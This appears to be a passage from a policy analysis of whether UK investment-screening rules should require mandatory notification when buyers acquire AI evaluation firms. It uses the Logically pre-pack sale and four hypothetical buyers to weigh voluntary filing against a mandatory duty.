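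Logically's work only partly resembled AI evaluation, because it mostly assessed what people posted. But a buyer of its shares might have had to notify under the existing rules, because Logically built software to identify misleading content. A buyer of its assets did not have to notify, whatever kind of work the company did. If the sale had included shares in a subsidiary such as Logically Facts, that part might have needed notification, but UKTN mentions only assets. Ministers could have called the purchase in, but nothing public suggests that they did.

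For evaluators, the form of the sale matters more than the buyer. It was a pre-pack, which an administrator agrees in advance and completes almost immediately after taking over the company. Competitors, customers and officials often learn about such a sale only after it is complete. A testing firm that ran out of money while an investor waited for clearance could be sold the same way. The investor who might have rescued it would have had to notify and wait, but the buyer who bought its files from the administrator would not.

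Administration sales are rare, and a government that cared about one small testing firm could watch it and use an interim order to block the transfer of sensitive files. Neither the Faculty case nor the Logically case is an example of a dangerous buyer getting past the current rules, and Condition B would not have changed the filing duty in either case. Condition B would add companies that only test AI, many of which are charities or young firms that have never sold a large stake. That may be why there is no good example.

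### Relying on voluntary filing instead

Without Condition B, ministers would rely on officials who notice deals and on buyers who choose to file, usually because they expect a call-in or want to rule one out, as White & Case explains.

Voluntary filing works only if buyers can tell which deals worry ministers. In the March 2026 consultation reply, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, 78% of respondents said they understood what makes a call-in or final order more likely, up from 63% in 2023. However, the largest group of respondents was law firms, and 69% of all respondents had dealt with the system before, whereas a first-time investor in a ten-person laboratory may never have heard of it.

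Four hypothetical buyers each want 30% of a frontier testing firm. A pension fund has nothing to hide and employs good lawyers. A British technology company is honest but careless about security. An investment fund secretly manages money for a hostile state, but wants to own the shares legally so that it can sell them later. A front company will ignore any rule that gets in its way.

If filing were voluntary, the pension fund might file to be certain of its position. The technology company would see no reason to file because it doesn't consider itself a threat. The state-backed fund and the front company would keep quiet. Officials would hear from the buyer they had least reason to worry about, and would have to find the other three themselves.

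Under a mandatory duty, the pension fund and the technology company would both file, and officials could ask the technology company to improve its security before the company saw anything. The state-backed fund would have to disclose its ownership, lie about it, cut its stake to 25%, or invest elsewhere. Lying would be risky, since ministers can reopen a clearance that rests on false information. The front company would still not file, but its purchase would be void.

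A void purchase is a serious problem for a buyer who wants to vote, collect dividends or sell the shares, but not for one who only wanted access to the files for a week. Making the purchase void also gives other people a reason to expose it. Katten suggests that buyers ask sellers to confirm that the target has not previously been through a notifiable deal without clearance, so the next investor in the testing firm might discover the front company's purchase. In a voluntary system, an unnotified deal is not void, so later investors have no such defect to find, and ministers lose the power to call the deal in after five years.

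Both sides could cite the six unnotified deals that ministers called in during 2025–26. Three of them ended in final orders, according to Baker McKenzie, while Clifford Chance counts five orders from the much larger number of notified deals. That leaves one of the nine orders unexplained, perhaps because the firms sorted the cases differently. Supporters of the present system could say that officials found dangerous deals without being notified. Supporters of a mandatory duty could reply that the dangerous deals were the ones nobody volunteered, and that nobody knows how many others officials missed. The high proportion of orders among the six partly reflects selection, since officials would be unlikely to seek out harmless deals to call in. Some of the six may also have needed a filing under the existing rules.

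Better monitoring might close much of the gap for evaluators. Very few British organisations test unreleased models, and AISI and the developers presumably know most of them. Officials could ask those evaluators to tell them about any serious approach from an investor, and could check Companies House, the public register that records anyone who holds more than 25% of a British company. This would cost almost nothing and would place no burden on the furniture chain. But the register shows a purchase only after it has happened, and a buyer acting through a nominee may not appear.

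Advance notice is most valuable for protecting secrets, since no later order can make a buyer forget them, but secrets can also leak in ways the duty doesn't cover. A hostile party usually needs shares or a great deal of money to distort an evaluator's findings for long, so the duty covers that danger better, even though ministers could often deal with it afterwards using their call-in power.

An evaluator can also file voluntarily itself, and founders who want developers to keep sending them models have a commercial reason to do so. The hardest case for a voluntary system is a sale where the founders are short of money, the investor offers a good price and asks them to keep the sale quiet, and the lawyers have no breach to warn them about because filing is optional.
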